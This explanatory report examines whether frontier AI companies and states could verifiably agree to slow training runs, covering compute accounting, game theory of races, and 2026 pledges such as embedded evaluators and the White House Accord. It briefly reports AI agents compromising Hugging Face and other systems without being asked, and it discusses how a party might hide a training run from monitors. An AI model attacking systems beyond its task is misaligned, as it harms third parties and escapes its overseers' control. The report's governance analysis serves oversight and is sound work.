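# Can competitors verifiably agree to slow frontier training runs?

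## What slowing a training run means, and what would have to be checked

A frontier training run trains an AI model meant to match or exceed the most capable existing models. Only a handful of companies can afford one, most of them American or Chinese. Some people inside those companies want a way for the companies to slow these runs together, which they call pacing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines pacing as intervening to delay when AI reaches a given level of capability.

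Much of the worry concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. A large part of what is missing is a way for competitors to check on one another, and how hard that is depends on what they agree to slow.

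### How companies make a frontier model

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text, compares its guess at each next word with the real one, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to improve the guess. Researchers track progress with pretraining loss, which falls as the guesses get better. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

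Both stages can occupy tens of thousands of chips at once. In pretraining, the chips have to exchange results constantly, so companies usually put them in one place or join the sites with very fast links. Reinforcement learning requires less constant communication. Much of its work is inference, which means running a model rather than adjusting it, because the model has to produce the attempts that get graded. Serving paying customers is also inference, which makes it harder for an outside observer to tell the two apart.

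Before the final run that produces a named model, researchers try ideas on small models, repeat the promising ones at larger scale, generate training data, and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' spending on R&D compute (computing power used) went to final runs. The share was about 10% of roughly $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024, and about 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. These estimates have wide error bars and measure dollars, not computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the gap in actual computation is probably smaller. Still, an agreement that covered only final runs would not restrict most of the spending. The final run can even shrink while the total grows. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks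 AI trends, concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5, though probably more once experiments are included.

AI systems now do part of this searching themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents, and the allocation of compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute during one week in July 2026, twice the share used for safety work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that an independent monitoring group found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before.

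The right target for a slowdown depends partly on how much of that speed-up comes from AI doing the work. METR, the monitoring group, put AI's share at 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for less than half, because Anthropic would also have bought more chips to test the extra ideas. On this view, good ideas and the chips to test them are each of little use without the other. If Tadepalli is right, limiting research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

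### Operations and chip-hours

An operation, often written FLOP, is one arithmetic step on a chip, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is its total number of operations. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 29 days on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common type in AI data centres. Each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so together they do 4 × 10^19 a second and finish the run in 2.5 million seconds.

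The example's figure for useful operations assumes that the chips reach about 40% of their peak, since an H100 can in principle do 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision common in training. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a variant with the same peak but slower memory and connections. At 15%, the same run on the same number of chips would last 78 days.

Chip-hours are the other common unit. An auditor may find them easier to count, because this requires only the number of chips and the time each was busy. The 29-day run takes about 69 million chip-hours. Renting the chips would cost between $100 million and $210 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assumed.

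More chips shorten the run. Epoch AI used the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centres to estimate that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. If every chip worked on the one job and no efficiency were lost in coordinating them, that fleet would finish the example run in 41 hours, while a site with 5,000 chips would need 19 months. No company would quite manage 41 hours, but a run on a large fleet could still finish with little warning.

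### Forms of slowdown

A halt stops training for a time, but it may cover only part of a company's training. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. The company gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its models had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test, and there was early evidence that an upcoming model might reach a "critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that resources moved to safety work during the pause. An agreement to halt would therefore have to specify which training it covers.

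A ceiling lets training continue up to a set size. That size is usually defined by the number of computing operations, although better algorithms keep lowering the number needed for a given capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross them until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached some milestone. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss measures the raw model and doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

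A waiting period puts time between one model and the next. The rule might forbid a new run for some months after the last, or require outside approval before a run starts. It might also make a company wait before using a new model in its own research, which Lifland calls an internal deployment lag. Lifland objects to delaying only the runs because researchers would keep finding better methods during the wait, and capability may jump when the next run uses them all. Competitors could also steal the methods in the meantime.

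Cutting the share of compute that goes to research addresses that problem directly. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate it with a company that spends 66% of its compute on capabilities work, meaning roughly anything that helps to make models more able. With pacing, the share falls to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Tadepalli uses a simple model, which Ryan Greenblatt devised, for how much such a cut would slow things. Software progress is proportional to

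(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

where labour includes work done by AI. If compute falls from 66 to 20 and labour stays the same, progress continues at about 58% of its former speed. The true drop should be larger, because AI labour itself runs on chips and Dean and Larsen put that use under the cap as well. The exponents are one modeller's choice, and the result is best read as a rough size.

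Someone would also have to decide which work counts as capabilities work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that counting everything a company does would be the simplest rule and would be robust, but they prefer to exempt some safety and product work so that companies can put the remaining compute to good use. In doubtful cases they would rather count a harmless project than miss one that speeds up AI.

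Any of these limits can apply all the time or only under some condition. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, favours an if-then rule. The rule would specify which automated research is likely to be dangerous and set thresholds. When a company crossed one, its compute and talent would move to other work, such as new applications.

### Checking declared work and finding hidden work

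Verification is any process that gives one party more confidence that another is keeping an agreement, typically by detecting violations. This definition closely follows Scher and Thiergart (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Verification has to detect defection, which means breaking the agreement, openly or in secret, while others keep it.

Most proposals rely on monitoring compute, because 100,000 chips need a building and a great deal of electricity, which makes them harder to hide than an idea for a better training method. According to a UN brief (2025), compute is also measurable, and only a few companies hold enough of it. Anthropic has called it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

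A verifier of compute has two separate tasks, checking declared activity and finding undeclared activity. In the first, a company might report that certain chips spent last week serving customers, and an auditor checks whether they did. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists other claims to check, such as that a training run followed agreed code and data. Undeclared activity happens on chips the auditor doesn't know about, perhaps in an undeclared data centre, which one party hides from the others. Checking the declared chips doesn't reveal it. Lifland argues that nearly every form of slowdown needs both kinds of verification, including forms whose rules never mention compute. For example, a company under a waiting period could run the forbidden model on machines that nobody monitors.

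Scher and Thiergart connect the two tasks through compute accounting, which means keeping a record of what all of an organisation's chips did. The verifier locates the chips, calculates how many chip-hours they could have supplied, subtracts the confirmed work, and checks whether the rest would be enough for a prohibited run. The records must be fairly precise. A fleet of 1.7 million chips supplies about 1.2 billion chip-hours in 30 days, and the example run needs 69 million, so if 6% of the fleet's time were unexplained, it could fit one such run every month.

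The unexplained time could also be spread across several sites, since distributed training splits a run among them. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run. Twenty such groups would match the 100,000 chips of the example, though they could lose some performance to slower connections. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitors may have to watch fairly small data centres, and that tracking chips through the supply chain is more promising than searching for secret buildings.

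Shutting data centres down is the easiest limit to check. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting them down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. If the data centres keep serving customers, verification must also show that they are running only inference. A cap on research compute is harder still to verify, because the auditor must tell one kind of research from another. Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that most technical methods needed years of development, though they thought physical access to data centres could often replace them.

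### Companies and states

The checks also have to suit whoever might cheat. Companies under one government can face auditors, demands for records, and lawsuits. Dean and Larsen propose including reports of compute use first in the safety frameworks that SB 53, a California law, requires of frontier developers, and later in financial disclosures, where false statements carry real liability. They expect that this liability would lead a chief executive to investigate the company's own figures with some care. Executives might still lie, or staff might hide work from them, but employees who knew could resign and talk. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective.

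Rival states have no common court to audit or punish them. Scher and Thiergart therefore design for a much stronger opponent, a government that takes part in AI development and uses state resources to defeat inspection. The example run costs perhaps $200 million in chip time, but a state that believed its security depended on leading in AI could spend billions on hiding such a run. It could also close a site to visitors, threaten its own citizens into silence, or tamper with the hardware that does the reporting. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough to withstand such tampering. A method that would convince OpenAI that Anthropic was complying might therefore do very little to reassure the US or Chinese government about the other.

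### Four questions for any agreement

Agreements to slow down vary so much that comparing them requires asking the same questions of each: what is limited, who can observe it, how soon a breach would be detected, and what would happen next. OpenAI's August pause illustrates these questions, although it was one company's decision and not an agreement. It limited some reinforcement learning and the largest run. Rivals could learn from the announcement what OpenAI intended, but not what its chips were doing.

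Detection lag is the time between a breach and its discovery by the other parties. Whether it is short enough depends on the length of the run. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing compute reports every two weeks. An accurate report on that schedule could expose the 29-day run about halfway through, when it could still be stopped. With yearly inspections, the other parties would probably find a finished model, which its owner could already have copied and used to develop the next one.

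OpenAI had promised its competitors nothing, so nobody would have had a claim against it if it had resumed early. Under an agreement, a party that resumed early might face a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of access to chips. The injured party could also respond by training at full speed again. Rival states can always retaliate this way without a court, but doing so ends the slowdown.

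## Why each competitor is tempted to keep going

A company that slows down alone takes on all the disadvantages of slowing but gets only part of the benefit, because its rivals can still build the system it fears. Game theory studies choices like this, where each party's result depends on what the others do. The table shows a simple version with two competitors. Each cell lists the company's payoff first and its rival's second.

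| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Company races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the company gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The company therefore races either way. The rival reasons the same way, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3.

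Now suppose racing is so dangerous that even beating a restrained rival is worth only 2. Each competitor then does best by doing whatever its rival does, whether that is restraint or racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a rabbit alone. A Fortune article (2026) argues that AI competition between countries looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

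### What decides between the two games

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries trying to build AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country picks a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The winner gets a payoff of A and the loser gets B. If either country accelerates, the added danger lowers both payoffs by c. A country that keeps the baseline pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is below one half.

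If a country accelerates while its rival stays careful, its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 1 − x. Its expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the value of winning and B the value of losing, but both countries suffer a harm c. If the gain is larger than c, they are in a prisoner's dilemma; if c is larger, they are in an assurance game. For example, if winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2, and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. A harm of 1 then makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma, and a harm of 2 makes it an assurance game. Once one country has accelerated, both suffer c whatever the other does. The other's best reply is therefore to accelerate too, since this improves its chance of winning without adding to the harm.

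*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, makes the choice to build depend on q, the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. Suppose winning is worth W, a catastrophe does harm D, and the outcome in which nobody builds is worth zero. Building while the rival holds back is then worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q exceeds W/(W + D). For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and the essay notes that the chief executives Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more.

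The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence cannot work unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. That is true under the formula only for someone who values winning more than they fear catastrophe. One commenter pointed out that such people may exist, since someone who expects advanced AI to cure ageing could believe that a fast win would decide whether they die or live for a very long time.

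How bad it would be to lose the race affects how sure a party must be that its rival will show restraint, though it doesn't affect the threshold. With the assurance payoffs above (3 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for an open race, 0 for restraining alone), restraint is the better choice if the rival is at least 50% likely to restrain too. If restraining alone yields -3 instead of 0, the rival must be at least 80% likely to do so. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) likewise argues that restraint is rational only for a side that is confident the other is constrained.

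Writers who disagree about whether restraint is rational often disagree about the payoffs. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, hold that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and concludes that they would sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. The two governments might also disagree about the payoffs. If one puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other at 20%, the first may be in a prisoner's dilemma while the second is in an assurance game, and the second has good reason to expect the first to cheat. It seems safer to design an agreement for the prisoner's dilemma, where confidence that the other side will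 comply isn't enough and cheating has to leave the cheater worse off.

### How quickly monitors must find a breach

The table describes a single choice, but an agreement runs for months or years, so the parties can punish cheating by going back to racing. T is the payoff from secretly continuing, R is the payoff from mutual restraint, and P is the payoff from an open race. The weight a party gives to next month relative to this one is d. A party with d = 0.95 values a payoff a year away at 54% of the same payoff today, while a party with d = 0.80 values it at 7%.

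A party that complies forever gets

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

A party that cheats gets T each month until the others find out, after L months, and P from then on:

[T(1 − d^L) + P·d^L]/(1 − d).

Complying is at least as good when

d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is one half. The patient party keeps the agreement if the others would detect a breach within about 13 months, because 0.95^13 is 0.51. The impatient party keeps it only if the others would detect a breach within about 3 months.

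Giving an inspector thirteen months assumes that an open race puts the parties back on equal terms, but a cheat who has finished a model keeps it. The 29-day example run would fit into that period thirteen times. The next table shows how the longest tolerable lag changes if the cheat keeps a head start, or if the initial gain from cheating is larger.

| Payoffs | Patient party (d = 0.95) | Impatient party (d = 0.80) |
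|---|---|---|
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 | 13 months | 3 months |
| Head start makes the open race worth 2 to the cheat | 7 months | 1 month |
| Secretly continuing is worth 9 | 5 months | 1 month |
| Head start makes the open race worth 3 to the cheat | none | none |

In the last row, the cheating competitor does as well in the open race as it did under the agreement, so the threat of a race no longer deters it. Either the punishment would have to take another form, such as cutting off its supply of chips, or monitors would have to catch the training run before it finished.

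The contest may also end permanently. Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of human-level AI as a single event that stops the game, and find cooperation easier to sustain when arrival in any given round is unlikely. A party that expects the end soon gives less weight to the future, as an impatient party does. Suppose the patient party thinks there is a 10% chance each month that the race will end, and places no value on anything after that point. Its effective d falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the tolerable lag drops from 13 months to 4. A fixed expiry date for the agreement causes a different problem. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. An open-ended agreement avoids this, at least in theory.

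### When knowing a rival's progress adds danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that more information can do harm as well as help. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity (e) measures how much each team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

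The model has three versions: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. In the last version, the leader can take only limited precautions, because a runner-up close behind could win by dropping its own. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. When two teams are nearly level, the winner takes almost no precautions.

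The formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters more, high enmity (μ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Shortcuts matter more, lower enmity (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the other conditions. The pattern is otherwise mixed, and in the second row open information is safer than private information.

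Several assumptions produce this result. Cutting precautions always makes a team faster, and only the winner's precautions matter. The teams choose once, without an agreement or a chance to respond later. Most importantly for verification, they learn about one another's capability but not conduct, and punishment in the repeated game above depends on learning about conduct. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to leave the dangerous equilibrium, but warn that secrecy may hinder the trust this would require.

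This result is therefore a weak argument against verification, but a good reason to be careful about what companies disclose. Proof that a company stayed under a limit doesn't have to reveal how good its models are, whereas a published capability score does. A detailed compute report may reveal something about both. Companies already publish their models' test scores, so competitors aren't completely ignorant of each other's progress anyway.

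An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a contest over powerful military technology is. This fits the version of the model with open information, in which a narrow lead is the most dangerous and both sides would gain the most from an agreement.

### Investors and followers

The payoffs in these models are invented, but the commercial temptation is easy to see. A frontier company has spent heavily on chips and needs customers to pay for them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that lifted Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion. They describe a fear that such models, at a fraction of the price, will turn AI into a commodity and ruin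 the leading companies' profit margins. A company that stops improving its models gives cheaper competitors time to catch up. If it is listed on a stock exchange, it also has shareholders who can sell as soon as a rival pulls ahead.

Public opinion gives competitors a reason to slow down. An Associated Press-NORC poll found in October that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast (cited in josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). Despite this concern, customers still buy the better model.

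How much a competitor would lose by pausing depends on how closely others follow. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by counting back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The average gap on Epoch AI's index was similar, at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026.

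The gap is wider for some abilities. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI measured a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

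All these comparisons use released models. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the real lead longer. Chinese companies could be holding models back too.

### How much a slower leader would lose

One answer from supporters of pacing is that going from very fast to fairly fast gives up little. Amodei, arguing for a slowdown in September, wrote that "Progress will still seem fast" (quoted in Cheng 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety work affects the American lead so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

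That may well be right about safety rules, but a slowdown can shrink a lead far more. If a follower keeps moving at the leader's old speed, the time it needs to catch up is the lead divided by the fraction of speed the leader gives up. If the leader slows by 10%, a three-month lead lasts 30 months. On Greenblatt's formula, the deep cut in research compute that Dean and Larsen describe would leave the leader at about 58% of its former speed. A three-month lead would then last about seven months, and a lead of six and a half months about fifteen. So the reply holds for mild or short slowdowns, including a two-week pause, which shortens the lead by at most two weeks. It doesn't hold for a deep cut lasting years, unless the follower slows as well.

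The follower might slow without agreeing to anything. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a domestic slowdown would also hold back China. Chinese companies would have worse American algorithms and models to steal, and weaker American models to distill, which means training their own models on those models' answers. *America First* also questions whether China would overtake the United States without a global agreement.

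The steady gap of three or four months could mean that followers mainly copy the leader or that they advance on their own at the same speed, so it can't settle which is happening. Copying can help a follower catch up with the leader but not pass it, so whether China could overtake depends on how fast it could advance unaided.

Compute shares allow a rough estimate of China's unaided speed. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a gap that US chip export rules help to maintain. If both countries had equal research labour, Greenblatt's formula would put China's unaided speed at (10/72)^0.45, or 41% of the American speed, too slow to overtake a US frontier running at 58%. But American companies don't pool their chips. If China put all of its compute into one project,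 against a single US company holding a quarter of the American total, the figure would be 77%, and China would overtake. The estimate leaves out a great deal, including how much of the compute goes to research.

Lifland and colleagues' argument therefore suggests that the US could slow down for some time before China caught up, though nobody can say how long. Anthropic can take little reassurance from it about OpenAI, since either company can advance without copying the other. The payoff table treats the parties as equals, but a US–China deal that freezes the present gap is worth less to China because it is behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse a deal that leaves it permanently second.

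A company unsure how rivals would respond could pause first and resume training if they don't follow, an approach Irving (2026) defends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. This limits the company's loss from pausing alone and gives rivals a reason to join. But the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause has changed what rivals do, and Irving doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence.

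## The promises US AI companies made in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each paused or delayed some of their training without waiting for a rival to join them. Leaders of Google DeepMind and SpaceX publicly agreed that AI development should slow down, and six US companies signed a safety accord at the White House. A competitor deciding whether to slow its own training would want to know how much of this it could verify and what it could do if another company broke its word.

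### Earlier calls to pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense at the time, because models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Researchers would therefore have had little to study during a pause. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

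Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main justification was a collective action problem: the danger depends on what every frontier developer does, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed. Anthropic could change the policy without anyone's consent because it hadn't made the promise to another company.

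A month earlier, Amodei had published a 38-page essay warning that superhuman AI could do civilisation-wide damage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he called the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable".

### From the June call to the September plan

In early June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development if AI systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage, but it didn't offer to go first. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported its warning that a one-sided slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers kept going. According to Quartz, Anthropic wanted several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. It acknowledged the difficulty, writing that "Training runs are far easier to conceal than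 missile silos" and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* found the proposal short on specifics. Anthropic offered treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and didn't answer the magazine's questions about the proposed brake. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't consider the proposal a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The timing gave his view some support. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had filed confidentially on 1 June to go public, and that it released a new leading model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. But releasing a finished model was consistent with Anthropic's proposal, which was only for a joint slowdown.

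The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July. Its signatories included the chief scientist of Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They asked the US government for tools but did not commit their employers to anything. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

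On 12 September, Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

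Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe, with outsiders to confirm that a company has done so, and that it doesn't mean halting training.

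*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his rivals replied within hours. Elon Musk of SpaceX, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early that afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of the three named a limit or a date. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, the public would know that their calls for a slowdown were a bid to capture the regulators or an election-season trick.

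### How embedded evaluators work

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. Ordinary outside evaluators test the models a company chooses to show them. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to staff. They can also report incidents and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that they get offices, access badges and company laptops.

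Anthropic has brought in more than one organisation. On 18 September it announced a partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. On 15 October it said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit monitoring group. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI has promised more than it has delivered. In September Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, but the company has since set a date only for hiring an external auditor.

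Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. It can, however, remove non-public information from what METR publishes. METR may then disclose that Anthropic removed material and whether any findings depended heavily on it.

The first big test of these promises came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason, since open knowledge of a rival's capabilities can make a race more dangerous. But it means that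 a competitor reading the report has to trust METR for much of it.

This matters less if the evaluator has a narrower job. METR could confirm in one sentence that a company didn't start pretraining before an agreed date, and that would reveal almost nothing about the model.

Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there because the law requires it and backs them with heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn far less than the engineers they work beside, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn as much, the money comes from people invested in Anthropic's success. Karpf sees a closer precedent in Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in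 a fraud scandal in 2001. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who writes that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is paying Accenture, even though it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It has also acknowledged that no standards exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report. METR's dependence is subtler. It wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier pilot with several companies, that its work relies on good relations with them and that this had influenced the pilot's design, which included a "silent exit option" for participants.

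The Enron comparison fits the Accenture arrangement better than it fits METR, which has published the extent of Anthropic's redactions and a finding about Anthropic's speed that adds to the case for regulating the company. Anthropic can dismiss its embedded evaluators until a law requires them. Karpf and Amodei disagree less about this than they seem to, because Amodei wants governments to make such evaluators compulsory. Karpf distrusts that too. He thinks Amodei favours rules that would make competitors adopt what Anthropic already does. He may be right, but a rule can help Anthropic and still let its competitors check on it.

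### The White House Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories don't include Amazon, which also develops AI models, or any Chinese company.

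The accord sets no limit on training. Basu summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police, nearly the opposite of what Amodei had proposed two weeks earlier. The White House had resisted a slowdown throughout September, mainly because it didn't want to lose the American lead over China. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows for later laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding.

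The companies set no dates in September. On 3 December, after they met the administration's AI task force, the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

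The auditors are probably the most useful part of these promises for pacing. If all six companies have an auditor, people will already be in place to check a later agreement on training limits. They would, however, need different skills and much more access to compute records than a general safety audit requires.

### What the companies actually slowed

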